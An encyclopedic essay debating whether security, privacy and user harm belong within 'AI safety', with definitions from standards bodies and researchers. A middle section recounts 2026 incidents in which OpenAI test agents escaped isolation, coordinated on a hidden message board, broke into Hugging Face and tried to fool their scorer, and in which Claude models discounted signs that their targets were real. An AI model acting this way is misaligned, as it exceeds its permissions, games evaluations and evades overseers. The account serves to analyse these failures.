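# Whether security, privacy and user harm belong within the definition of AI safety

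## What safety, security, privacy and reliability mean

AI safety is the field that tries to prevent accidents, misuse and other harm from artificial intelligence (AI) systems. It took shape in the 2010s, when a few researchers began to write about how machine-learning systems fail and whether people could keep control of systems far more capable than those of the time. In 2023 the British and American governments each founded an AI safety institute. The large AI companies now publish safety frameworks and tests alongside their models.

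"AI safety" also refers to a property of a system, and people disagree about what that property is. Some mean freedom from accidents, others freedom from catastrophe, and others freedom from any harm the system causes. Fearnley and Habli (2025), in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, found no clear consensus among practitioners or academics about what a safe AI system is.

People disagree most about whether AI safety includes security, privacy and harm to ordinary users. Many security professionals hold that a system is not safe if it leaks private data or a stranger can hijack it, whatever its developer says about extreme risks. One can reply that such faults are real but belong to cybersecurity, data protection and consumer law, older fields with their own staff. The disagreement is partly about substance and partly a result of people in different trades using the same words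 differently, so this section starts by defining the terms.

### Harm, risk and the engineering sense of safety

Harm is a loss to someone or something that matters, such as an injury, a death, a wrecked car, or a medical record leaked to an employer. Engineers usually use a narrower definition. *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide for people who draft technical standards from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, defines harm as injury to people, damage to their health, or damage to property or the environment. Under this definition, the leaked medical record counts as harm only if the leak leads to one of these.

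A hazard is anything that could cause harm. Risk combines the likelihood of that harm with its severity. ISO/IEC divide the likelihood into people's exposure to the hazard, the chance that something goes wrong, and the chance of avoiding or limiting the harm when it does. For example, a forty-kilogram delivery robot moving along a pavement is a hazard. The risk depends on how many people walk there, how often the robot's camera software fails to detect a child, whether the robot is slow enough for the child to step aside, and how badly a collision would hurt.

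No robot of this kind has zero risk, so engineers ask whether the risk is acceptable. ISO/IEC (1990) defined safety as "freedom from unacceptable risk of harm", using wording from a 1986 guide. The 2014 edition uses "tolerable" instead of "acceptable" and treats the two as synonyms. In this engineering sense of safety, harm includes harm to people, property or the environment.

The definition doesn't set a numerical limit for tolerable risk. ISO/IEC say the limit depends on the current values of society in a given context, and list cost and technical feasibility among the factors that help determine it. They also want it reviewed as technology improves, since a risk that was too expensive to remove ten years ago may be cheap to remove now. Fearnley and Habli say that deciding what is acceptable takes a value judgement, and that no universal standard exists. So two people can agree on every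 fact about the delivery robot, including its collision rate, and still disagree about whether it is safe.

To make a product acceptably safe, the designer works out who will use it (including children and frail people), how they will use it and which hazards arise, then estimates and reduces each risk, repeating the process until the risk is tolerable. Design changes come first, guards second and warnings last, because guards fail and people ignore warnings. For an AI assistant that reads email, a design change might be to leave out the ability to send messages, while a filter for suspicious text would be a guard.

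ISO/IEC also advise drafters to avoid the word "safe" where they can and name the objective instead, as in "protective helmet" rather than "safety helmet". The public tends to hear "safe" as protection from all hazards, which no product offers. By that advice, "AI safety" is a poor label. Most of the arguments about it would end if everyone had to write out what the protection was against.

### Security and the words around it

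Security is the protection of a system and its data against people who attack or misuse them. AI security protects AI systems in the same way, including their model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model. People usually distinguish security from safety by whether there is an adversary, so a passenger with a bomb is a security problem for an aircraft, while an engine that wears out is a safety problem.

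Security professionals traditionally measure security by three properties, and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) sorts attacks on AI systems in much the same way.

Confidentiality means that only people with permission can read information. It fails when an attacker plants instructions in a document and a chatbot that reads it sends the user's private conversation to the attacker. Integrity means that data and a system's behaviour stay as their rightful owners set them. It fails when someone alters a stop sign just enough for a car's vision software to mistake it for a speed-limit sign. Availability means that people entitled to a service can use it when they need it. It fails when an attacker sends a model queries that take so much computation that everyone else has to wait.

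NIST has a further category for generative AI, which produces content such as text or images. In this category, misuse enablement, an attacker gets around restrictions that the system's owner placed on it, such as those against output that could hurt other people. The familiar example is a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to answer a request it would otherwise refuse. Misuse enablement doesn't fit neatly under either security or safety, because security researchers study the technique as an attack, but AI companies usually class the safeguard it defeats as a safety measure.

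NIST's taxonomy leaves out failures that involve no attacker, such as ordinary inaccuracy. If a chatbot invents a drug dose when nobody has tampered with it, that is not a security flaw under the taxonomy, even if the dose is dangerous.

The experts in Axios' *Untangling safety from AI security is tough, experts say* (2025) agreed that AI security means protecting models from outside threats, but disagreed about what AI safety means. That contrast is roughly right, though definitions of security vary too. The *Security* entry in the wiki CIPedia gives a definition from ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, that adds accountability, authenticity and reliability to the traditional confidentiality, integrity and availability. The same entry includes a definition from an EU electricity directive in which "security" covers "technical safety".

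Several other terms come up throughout the dispute:

- Privacy is people's control over information about them or, on another view, the proper flow of that information. NIST observe that researchers who study attacks on AI often say "privacy" where security people say "confidentiality", so that a "privacy attack" may be the theft of a company's model weights, with no person's secrets involved.
- Reliability is how consistently a system does what its specification requires. It is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety. A film recommender can be erratic and hurt nobody, and a weapon can be dependable.
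- Misuse is the use of an AI system by a person to cause harm on purpose. ISO/IEC use the word more widely. Their "reasonably foreseeable misuse" is any use the supplier did not intend but could have predicted from ordinary human behaviour, such as a teenager treating a homework chatbot as a therapist.
- Alignment is the extent to which an AI system pursues the goals its developers or users intend. Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific review for policymakers, note that the intentions in question may be those of developers, users, particular communities or society as a whole. These can conflict.
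- Prompt injection is an attack in which text that an AI system reads, such as an email or a web page, carries instructions that the system then follows. It works because a language model receives its instructions and its data through the same channel, and nothing in that channel reliably marks which is which.
- User harm is harm to a person who uses an AI system, and it may be financial, physical or psychological.

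The difference between the two senses of "misuse" matters because ISO/IEC's wording neither mentions nor excludes attackers. Someone could argue that attacks on anything connected to the internet are now as predictable as children climbing on furniture, so an engineer who follows the guide has to plan for them. Someone else could answer that the guide is about consumers and their habits, and that extending it to criminals changes its subject.

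### One word or two

English has separate words for safety and security, but many other languages have a single everyday word for both. Spiekermann, writing about the confusion between the terms, lists German *Sicherheit*, Spanish *seguridad*, Portuguese *segurança* and Swedish *säkerhet*. Lecture slides from the University of Edinburgh's *Security, Privacy & Safety of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) add Welsh *diogelwch* and Arabic *amān*. The French title of ISO/IEC's guide to safety uses *sécurité*. The Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025) makes the stronger claim that English is one of the few languages that distinguish the two.

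The Chinese word 安全 (*ānquán*) can mean either "safety" or "security", which makes it difficult to translate. In October 2023 a Chinese standards committee, TC260, published a draft standard for chatbots and similar services, and gave its English title as "basic security requirements". The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, instead translated the title as *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Feedback)* (2023), explaining in a note that the text is mostly about accidents and unforeseen problems and less about deliberate sabotage. Both choices are defensible. The draft's 31 listed risks include algorithmic bias and the disclosure of personal information, and it also tells companies to do further 安全 work on cybersecurity and data protection. The English version of TC260's *AI Safety Governance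 Framework (V1.0)* uses both words, and its principles for "AI safety governance" begin with a commitment to "sustainable security".

Yicai's *科学释义AI安全，守护AI生态健康发展* (2026), a September editorial from the Chinese financial news outlet, sets out to define AI 安全 and includes two kinds of worry under the term. One is that AI will escape control, a fear the editorial associates with the leading AI companies. The other is that AI will cause disorder as it enters daily life, through personal assistants that make decisions for people, leaks of private information, and uncertainty about who owns data and who is responsible for an assistant's mistakes. Yicai wants separate policies for each. It likens the fear of lost control to early anxieties about steam engines and cars, and treats the disorder as the problem people face now.

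The dispute is only partly an accident of English. The linguistics chapter *Security, Sicherheit, ānquán* (2024) compares the English, German and Chinese words and finds that their meanings differ more than many people would expect. It also identifies two separate senses of *ānquán*. The Yicai editors had only one word to use, but they still distinguished two subjects. A shared word makes a broad reading of "AI safety" feel natural, but it does not show that the things it covers are alike.

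### Scope, dependence and priority

People who argue about whether security belongs in AI safety are often arguing about three different things.

The scope question is what the term "AI safety" should cover, which people can settle by agreement, well or badly. The dependence question is whether an insecure system can be safe. The answer depends on the system and the kind of harm being considered, and a decision about vocabulary cannot change it. The priority question is which harms should get money and attention first. That depends on how large and how likely the harms are, and how much good additional money would do.

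Suppose a hospital uses an AI system to set insulin doses, and the system's server still has its factory password. An engineer there might think the scope of "AI safety" should be limited to how such systems go wrong by themselves, leaving passwords to the security team. She could still refuse to call this system safe without contradicting herself, because its safety depends on its security: anyone who guesses the password can order a fatal dose. She could also consistently want next year's budget to go to ordinary dosing errors, if those hurt more patients than intruders do.

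What counts as AI safety is a separate question from what safety depends on and which harms are worst. A hijacked assistant is dangerous, so safety depends on security, but counting security as part of AI safety takes a further argument. Intensive care depends on electricity, for example, but nobody classes power stations as part of patient safety. Similarly, the fact that extinction is worse than a leaked inbox doesn't exclude leaks from AI safety, just as rabies is still a disease even though heart disease kills far more people.

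Bengio and colleagues define safety and security in separate glossary entries. An AI system is safe if it is unlikely to cause harm, through malicious misuse or malfunction, and secure if it is resilient to technical interference, such as cyberattacks. Under "risk factors" they give the example of poor cybersecurity, which makes it easier for malicious people to obtain a system and misuse it, so safety still partly depends on security.

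### What hangs on the word

If nothing but dictionaries were at stake, the scope question could wait. But institutions have built "safety" into their names, procedures and budgets.

The British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The Center for AI Policy then warned of a dangerous narrowing of focus, and Axios reported that a narrow approach might leave out bias in automated decisions.

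The definition of safety also affects companies' launch decisions. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. Developers or regulators can use one to decide whether to release a system. An email assistant that leaks its users' messages can pass if "safe" covers only catastrophe, but the same evidence would fail it if "safe" also covers privacy.

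The meaning of "safety" also affects what people must report and to whom. Bengio and colleagues describe incident reporting as documenting and sharing cases where an AI system failed, or someone misused it, in a potentially harmful way. A duty to report only "safety incidents" may or may not cover the theft of a database of conversations, depending on who interprets the term.

The distinction between safety and security can also affect which flaws outsiders can report to companies, often for a reward. Piao, Li and Woods, at the University of Edinburgh, studied the disclosure policies of AI vendors and found that 36% had no public channel for reports. Among policies that addressed a given flaw, the share that made it eligible was 90% for model extraction (copying a model by querying it), 71% for prompt injection, 45% for harmful outputs, 27% for jailbreaks and 17% for hallucination, in which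 a model presents false information as fact. Vendors often treated the output problems as safety matters, not security ones. Their reasons may be practical rather than evasive, since some of these flaws are hard to reproduce and some have no known fix. Still, a researcher who finds a chatbot giving dangerous medical answers may learn that the reward scheme covers only security bugs.

The definition of "AI safety" also affects which research gets funded. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) came out of a meeting that Singapore convened in May 2026 to drive public and private investment in "AI safety research". Its summary refers to safety incidents that affect millions of users, which suggests a fairly broad reading of the term. A funder who took the term to cover only catastrophes would set different priorities, and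 a researcher working on chatbots that leak data would have to look for a grant elsewhere.

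## The case security professionals make

The dispute over what AI safety includes grew much sharper in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company without being told to. An agent is an AI model that works through a long task by itself, running commands and using other software. The company was Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for developers to share.

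### The Hugging Face break-in

OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could exploit software flaws. To measure their full abilities, it ran them with fewer safeguards than its public products have, inside virtual computers that it meant to keep off the internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents got onto the internet anyway, broke into Hugging Face's systems over several days from about 9 July, and broke into parts of OpenAI's own research network. Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, before it knew whose agents had attacked it. A security alert on 19 July led OpenAI's staff to the cause, and OpenAI announced its role two days later.

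METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, sent two of its staff and a researcher from the safety group Redwood Research to study the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, shared a message board and posted more than 70,000 messages and files on it. About 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have joined mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. They gained nothing from the attack. Most already had the answer they needed but wrongly believed that the scorer would check how they had got it.

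The direct damage was limited. Hugging Face found that the agents had reached some internal datasets and several credentials, but it found no sign of tampering with its public models. *The Hugging Face Incident Was a Governance Failure*, by the security company Recorded Future, reports that the customer content involved was limited to five datasets, apparently all connected with such tests. The clean-up was expensive, though. Hugging Face rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure, according to the security training organisation SANS. In *Secure What Is Already Here* (2026), Rob T. Lee, a forensics specialist and SANS's former chief of research, cites an OpenAI figure of three million hours of chip time for its own clean-up, which press sources priced at between $4 million and $15 million.

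OpenAI traced the agents' conduct to four patterns: cheating for a better score, refusing to give up on tasks that looked impossible, communicating without permission, and picking up goals from one another. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 problems in the test, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board were among those 198.

OpenAI also found fault with its own precautions. It had not applied the protections it uses for customers or, for this test, switched on the monitors that check a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. One of its teams had noticed a message board and forbidden internet access in late May. The leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not know about the board or understand what it meant.

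METR's team looked only at how the agents behaved, reasoned and worked together. Greenblatt (2026), the Redwood researcher on the team, notes that the effectiveness of the safeguards and the extent of the break-in were out of scope. Independent researchers have therefore examined the alignment side of the incident, but information about the security side comes mostly from the two companies and their advisers.

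Between 30 July and 9 September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The instructions described a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet. In August, Sancho (2026) wrote in *The Next AI Safety Challenge Isn't Intelligence, it's Authority* that the models had mistaken the real systems for part of the exercise. But Anthropic's September report, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, found that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real, and judged the behaviour misaligned.

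### Alignment failure or neglected precautions

*The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, by the computer scientists Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), describes two reactions to the incidents. AI safety researchers largely saw a crisis of alignment, because the agents had pursued goals that nobody gave them. On this view, the problem gets worse as agents become more capable and learn to reason covertly. Security practitioners largely saw companies that had skipped basic precautions, and they did not think the agents had reached a new milestone in hacking.

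Fortune's *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (2026) describes years of warnings from safety researchers that others dismissed as hypothetical or alarmist. Some security professionals had also seen such an incident coming, but they drew the opposite lesson from it. Joshua Saxe, formerly the technical lead for AI security at Meta, told ChinaTalk in *Cyber Apocalypse, Now?* that Anthropic, Meta, the testing company Irregular and the British government's institute had all had similar incidents within about a year. He said the industry knew this could happen and did not take the basic measures. Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer and chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, wrote that "ordinary security engineering" would have stopped the agents well short of Hugging Face's data.

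A good deal of evidence supports the charge of neglect, some of it from OpenAI. The company says that its present monitors, had they been running, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate may be somewhat generous, since OpenAI had studied the incident and used hindsight to improve its monitoring for the review.

"Basic" may be too strong a word, however. The agents got out by combining previously unknown flaws in a setup that OpenAI had tested. Saxe's list of similar incidents looks like evidence of a careless industry, but because it includes a government institute and a specialist testing firm, it is also some evidence that these agents are hard to contain.

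Some evidence also supports the alignment reading. Some security writers thought the break-in happened because the model misunderstood the situation. *When the attacker is an AI agent*, from the security company Sophos, says the model did not see the difference between the authorised test and an intrusion. METR's transcripts don't fit that explanation well, because many agents recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task and joined anyway. Others read the same board and declined. OpenAI also found that complex cheating had become more common during a training run that helped produce the main model involved, and that the training had then reinforced it. Better network isolation would have contained that tendency but not removed it.

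Both accounts can be true of the same event. An aircraft can crash both because a bolt cracked and because an inspector missed the crack. The two groups disagree about which fault to spend money on first.

Kapoor and Narayanan agree with the security practitioners that the incidents are "primarily a security story", and they think known techniques would have prevented the Hugging Face attack. They reject the assumption, common among safety researchers, that agents acting outside human control are catastrophic in themselves, and would rather identify particular dangers, such as automated hacking, and defend against each. But they say thirty-year-old methods will not be enough. They consider AI control, which means keeping capable agents within limits, an unsolved problem that needs new research, usable tools, and companies organised so that staff apply them. They expect extra money to do more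 good in AI control than in alignment. They also admit they were wrong to assume that companies would take basic control precautions.

The dispute is partly about authority. *AI Safety and Cybersecurity Should Be Allies. Instead, They're at Odds* (Booth, 2026) describes the two communities as clashing over how to keep AI under control and who gets to decide whether it is safe. If a security team can call a system only insecure, not unsafe, it may have to file a bug report instead of holding up the release.

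### The argument in steps

The security professionals' wider case does not depend on Hugging Face. Put in order, it runs like this:

1. AI systems already harm people by leaking private data, by following an intruder's instructions and by giving wrong answers.
2. A system that does these things in foreseeable use is not safe, in the ordinary sense of the word.
3. Security practice has methods for preventing and investigating such failures.
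4. So AI safety should cover these harms, and people should judge AI systems by those methods.

AI systems already harm people, but the extent of the harm is less certain. The Hugging Face attack is an awkward example of harm from AI systems in use, because OpenAI had not released the main model involved and the attack did no known harm to ordinary people. It shows instead that systems can do damage before anyone deploys them. Better examples are more mundane, such as an app that exposes its users' images or a tool that gives a wrong answer in a hospital. Khlaaf has said that AI's poor reliability and accuracy in life-or-death settings worry her far more than extinction does. Much of the evidence on hijacked agents comes from security researchers who attack products to show that it can be done, which proves that flaws exist but is little guide to how many people they have hurt. This uncertainty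 affects how much priority present harms should get more than whether they belong within AI safety.

In the ordinary sense of the word, most people would not call an assistant safe if a stranger's email could make it forward their bank statements. In the engineering sense, however, calling it unsafe requires showing that the risk is unacceptable, and a list of incidents cannot show that without some idea of how often people use the system without problems. What counts as "foreseeable" is also open to dispute. Many security people count attacks as foreseeable and therefore say that an insecure system cannot be safe.

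Security offers many relevant techniques. In Johnson's *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* (2026), Matt Hartman, a former senior official at the US government's cybersecurity agency, lists monitoring what agents do, restricting their permissions and detecting abnormal behaviour. Diana Kelley of Noma Security, quoted in SC Media's *Trump pushes back on Anthropic CEO's call for an AI slowdown*, adds dividing networks into separate parts and, where appropriate, disconnecting machines from them entirely. Such controls are attractive because they limit what a system can reach, whatever it is trying to do. Sancho concludes that an agent's authority now matters more than its intelligence.

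These techniques address fewer harms than the argument requires. Dividing a network does not stop a chatbot from inventing a drug dose. Restricting permissions limits the damage from prompt injection, but an email assistant has to read strangers' messages and send replies to be useful, so some of the danger remains.

Some of the most experienced security professionals doubt that the methods for containing capable agents exist yet. Katie Moussouris, who helped write the international standards for reporting software flaws, compares the present state of AI to Marie Curie carrying radium in her pockets. *OpenFace*, her essay for her company, Luta Security, says that laboratories and government testers need to be able to contain and monitor an escaping agent and warn the people it might harm, and that none of this exists today. Bruce Schneier, a long-standing writer on security, calls the incident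 "a major security failure" in *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle* (2026). He also compares the models to genies, which grant a wish in a way the wisher did not want. He argues, much as alignment researchers do, that human language always leaves goals underspecified, so forbidding one bad shortcut leaves others open.

In hindsight, the most useful precaution was reading a model's written reasoning to catch bad intentions, a technique that comes from AI research and has no real counterpart in protecting a bank's servers. OpenAI also found that its normal product setup, including the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives, could cut the models' tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold. That setup changes how the agent behaves, while a firewall would only limit what it could reach.

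AI companies' safety measures can also conflict with security work. When Hugging Face's staff gave records of the attack to leading commercial models for analysis, the models' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. The staff ran a Chinese model on their own machines instead. Schneier and Moussouris both conclude that such restrictions hurt defenders. Hugging Face was more careful, saying that its experience was not an argument against safety measures on commercial models. Putting misuse and security under one heading would not remove this conflict, but it might make someone responsible for weighing one against the other.

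Someone can accept all of this and still call the repair cybersecurity. The better reason for widening the term "AI safety" is practical. When a company announces that it has tested a model for safety, customers understand the word in its ordinary sense. If the tests covered only weapons and runaway agents, customers will assume they covered more than they did.

The claim about methods is harder to defend because people who want a broad scope disagree about which standard to use. Khlaaf, who has worked on nuclear plants, energy grids and other systems whose failure can kill people, uses the standard of safety engineering. The podcast *Computer Says Kill* presents her charge that the AI industry is redefining and narrowing that established field. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) point to the risk thresholds that grew out of the first analyses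 of nuclear systems, and call for democratic deliberation about how much harm from AI people will accept. A penetration test, in which hired experts try to break into a system, can show that an intruder can get in, but it can't determine how much harm is acceptable.

### One job or two

Lee accepts most of these premises but still treats AI safety and cybersecurity as different jobs "that look identical when described badly". He compares AI safety to teaching a teenager the rules of the road, and cybersecurity to making sure that the seatbelts and brakes work. The comparison works less well when the driver can take the brakes apart, which is roughly what OpenAI's agents were doing. But his practical complaint doesn't depend on it. Three researchers on AI risk briefed US senators in September 2026, and none of them had spent a career in cybersecurity, forensics or incident response. When a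 model escapes its test environment, Lee wants trained investigators to establish a timeline, preserve evidence and assess the damage. He wants safety researchers, security staff and investigators to work together in separate roles.

Recorded Future treats containment as part of AI safety. It calls the Hugging Face incident both a governance failure and "a failure of AI safety", and the remedies it lists under that description are security controls, such as strict network isolation and separate credentials.

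*AI security has finally become an AI safety concern*, by the founder of the Australian firm Mileva Security Labs, uses the usual test for separating security from safety, which is whether there is an adversary, and adds that the adversary may itself be an AI. The test works well for a chatbot, but the Hugging Face attack was both a safety failure for OpenAI, whose own models did the harm, and a security breach for Hugging Face, where the intruder was software. Asking whether anyone meant the harm doesn't help much either, since no person did. Lee's separate jobs are easy to keep separate inside one company, but less easy when the same event is a safety failure for one company and a security incident for another.

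Many of the people in this debate stand to earn money if the answer to dangerous AI is better security controls. Sancho, Kelley and Hartman work for technology or security companies, and Saxe has just co-founded one. Moussouris's essay ends with an invitation to contact her firm, and Recorded Future's ends with an advertisement for a webinar.

AI companies have the opposite incentive, because reports that a model was capable enough to escape its containment help advertise it. The security researcher Marcus Hutchins told Straight Arrow News in *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* that OpenAI's announcement was mainly public relations and only secondarily an admission. The charge of neglect holds up after allowing for these interests, because Khlaaf makes it from a research institute, Kapoor and Narayanan make it as academics, and OpenAI conceded much of it even though doing so somewhat damaged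 its reputation.

Money also shapes what security people work on. In *How do we convince more cybersecurity professionals to care*, the founder of an AI security business recalls that most organisations had little interest in highly capable AI or long-term risk, but would pay for help with data privacy, compliance and reputation. The founder adds that these were often different symptoms of one underlying problem, which supports a broad definition. The founder's account also suggests why a profession that depends on such contracts may give little thought to disasters that no client has asked about.

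### The missing habit of modelling catastrophe

Security professionals are least patient with predictions of disaster. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned that within six to twelve months a swarm of agents might use a botnet, a network of hijacked computers under one controller, to take over the whole internet. Ciaran Martin, former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, replied that this was "not a credible warning". Amodei had not explained how the swarm would break into so many different systems, keep control of them or escape the police. *AI Security Risks* (Brenner, 2026) sets out Martin's reasoning that the scenario works only if three decades of defences are missing or fail together. Juan Andres Guerrero-Saade, of the security company SentinelOne, told Johnson that people were using cybersecurity as "an excuse for these AI doomer arguments",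 though he took the hacks themselves seriously.

Others in the profession are less sure. Dana Simberkoff, chief information security officer at the software company AvePoint, told SC Media that nobody fully understands why these systems behave as they do, and that even something short of the worst case could be catastrophic. Some of the confident dismissals also go further than their evidence supports. Matt Tait, formerly of the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, put the chance of Anthropic's best models copying themselves out and running elsewhere at zero, because they need machines found almost only in data centres. His argument is strong for the largest models, but it is less reassuring in general if Schneier is right that many smaller models, including some that anyone can download, could have carried out the Hugging Face attack.

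Kapoor and Narayanan share much of the practitioners' scepticism but make the sharpest reply to them. In *A big-tent or small-tent AI safety movement?*, published in AI as Normal Technology, they write that cybersecurity has "no culture of modeling systemic or catastrophic risks", unlike finance or the study of pandemics. The field has kept losses from everyday attacks manageable, but markets are bad at pricing rare disasters. The insurance market Lloyd's has said that cyber losses could greatly exceed what insurers can absorb, and it does not cover severe attacks backed by states. Kapoor and Narayanan find Amodei's wording somewhat hyperbolic but think the possibility he describes deserves study. They think security experts have the right skills to study it but seem not to find it worth thinking about.

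Martin and his critics apply different standards of proof. A security officer who hears alarming claims every week is right to ask for a plausible route of attack before spending money. Pandemic planners cannot wait to learn which virus will come, so they work from ranges of likelihood and loss. If people judged AI safety only by security's usual methods, they would handle frequent losses well but rare ones poorly.

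But "no culture" is an overstatement. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026), a study of warning signs that AI is escaping human control, came out five months before the Hugging Face attack, and Verma is a cybersecurity professional. Lee has also begun to analyze Amodei's botnet as an investigator would. He points out that hijacked cameras cost the attacker nothing to run, but agents need computing power to think, so the attacker leaves behind either an account that a provider can shut off or a large order for chips and electricity.

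## Safety as the prevention of accidents

Safety is usually separated from security by whether there is an adversary, and some researchers turn this test into a definition based on intent. They define AI safety as the prevention of unintended harm and AI security as the defense of systems against attack. A pedestrian's death is then a safety failure if a self-driving car didn't detect the pedestrian in heavy rain, but a security failure if a hacker disabled the car's brakes.

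### From accidents to intent

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) gave machine-learning researchers an early version of this idea. It defines accidents as "unintended and harmful behavior" that can result from a badly designed AI system. Public discussion of accidents had mostly been about superintelligent machines with badly chosen goals, and the paper argues that it is more productive to discuss practical faults in machine learning.

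"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" uses a robot that cleans offices as its running example. The robot's designers may give it the wrong objective. If it is rewarded for seeing no mess, for example, it may switch off its own vision. The designers may also know what they want but be unable to check often enough whether the robot is doing it, so it throws out somebody's phone along with the sweet wrappers. Or the objective may be fine but the robot learns badly, for instance by trying a wet mop on an electrical socket.

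Nobody attacks the robot in any of these examples. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" "strongly support[s]" work on privacy, security and fairness, but addresses another class of problem. A footnote distinguishes security, where a criminal attacks somebody else's AI system, for example by fooling a face-recognition camera, from abuse, where the criminal uses an AI system to attack other people.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* limits its own subject to accidents, without ruling on what the word "safety" covers. It lists privacy and security among the neighbouring topics under the heading "Related Problems in Safety", and says that many of these topics overlap with accidents. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (Raji and Dobbe, 2024) later matched three of the earlier paper's problems with real cases, looking for aspects of each failure that such frameworks neglect.

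*AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) defines AI safety as a system's property of avoiding "unintended harmful outcomes to individuals, environments, or institutions", even when its inputs, goals, training data or surroundings are uncertain. It defines AI security as a system's resilience to "intentional attacks on its data, algorithms, or operations", so that the system keeps its confidentiality, integrity and availability. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of research on agents, adopts both definitions.

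This definition of safety covers any kind of harm, including psychological harm, biased decisions, wrong medical advice and even human extinction, as long as no attacker caused it. A chatbot that accidentally misleads a user is therefore a matter for AI safety, while the theft of a patient's records falls under AI security. The range of harms is much wider than the injury and damage that ISO and IEC count as harm.

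The first International AI Safety Report, published in January 2025, counted a system's "being used for nefarious purposes" as a safety failure. Lin and colleagues object to this looser usage because they think blurred terms misdirect research and policy. In the lecture slides *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, Lin (2025) gives the example of proposals about "secure" learning-enabled systems, which "were all declined". This seems to refer to a US National Science Foundation programme on *safe* learning-enabled systems, whose call for proposals excluded research on defending them against adversaries. The funder had drawn the distinction that Lin recommends, and applicants who missed it wasted their time.

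### The checksum and the forger

Lin and colleagues explain the distinction with an example from communications. Suppose Alice sends Bob an instruction to pay £100. She adds a checksum, a short number that anyone can calculate from the message using a public rule. A toy rule would be to add up the digits, which gives 1. If noise on the line turns 100 into 900, Bob gets 9 instead of 1 and asks Alice to send the message again. Real networks use rules that catch far more errors, such as the cyclic redundancy check (CRC). With a CRC, Alice sends the message *m* together with *S* = CRC(*m*).

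Now suppose Eve controls the line. She changes 100 to 900 and also changes the checksum to 9. Bob's sum comes out right, so he pays £900. A better public rule wouldn't help, because Eve can follow it as easily as Alice can.

Alice and Bob can stop Eve by agreeing in advance on a secret key, *k*. Alice computes a message authentication code (MAC) from the message and the key, *S* = MAC(*m*, *k*), and Bob repeats the computation with his copy of the key. Eve can still alter the amount, but without the key she can't compute the code for the altered message, so Bob rejects it. He also rejects a message that noise has damaged, because its code no longer matches.

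Bob loses the same £800 whether noise or Eve altered the message, but a checksum is enough against noise and useless against Eve. A list of only the possible harms ("Bob pays the wrong amount") would not show this difference. To choose a defence, an engineer therefore has to know what might cause the harm.

But the example also supports keeping the two fields together. The MAC catches both kinds of change, so if Alice and Bob can manage a secret key, they don't need to know whether noise or a forger altered the message. Neither method helps if Alice types 900 by mistake, because her message then arrives exactly as she sent it, with a valid code. Her mistake is closer than noise to what Amodei and colleagues meant by an accident, since their robot also does exactly what somebody mistakenly asked for.

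### Average cases and worst cases

Qi, Huang and colleagues (2024) explain in *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* why safety and security engineers work differently. Safety work mostly assumes that faults occur at a fairly stable rate, so with enough data an engineer can estimate how often each will occur and reduce the average. Security work assumes that an attacker is looking for weaknesses. If one question in a million makes a chatbot reveal a customer's address, and customers ask a million questions a day, the chatbot will leak about one address a day. But an attacker who finds such a question can ask it repeatedly and cause a leak each time.

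Let *L*(*x*) be the loss when the system receives input *x*. Safety engineers try to reduce the average of *L*(*x*) over the inputs the system is likely to receive, while security engineers try to reduce its maximum over all the inputs an attacker could choose. A defence can keep the average low and still leave the maximum high, and security researchers often reject a defence once a single attack has succeeded against it.

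These habits mislead people who carry them into the other field. A security specialist may dismiss a cheap measure because a determined attacker could get round it, even though it would prevent many accidents. Qi and colleagues discuss watermarks, hidden marks that identify text or images as machine-made. A skilled attacker can remove them, but they still help when nobody tries to. Legislators can make the opposite mistake by expecting watermark rules that work well among honest users to stop forgers too.

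Determined criminals would not plainly ask a model for help with a crime, so a safety specialist who tests it that way may wrongly conclude from its refusal that criminals can't use it. Qi and colleagues see a sign of this bias in Meta's 2023 technical report on its Llama 2 models, which uses "safety" 299 times and "security" five times, each time in a general context. The word count is crude evidence, since a report can discuss attacks without using the word "security", but Qi and colleagues also say that such reports seldom examine adversarial weaknesses systematically.

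Engineers sometimes have to trade one kind of protection for the other. In adversarial training, developers show a model deliberately misleading inputs so that it learns to resist them, but this can make it less accurate on ordinary inputs. So although the MAC's defence against the forger also protects against noise, the same isn't true of AI defences in general.

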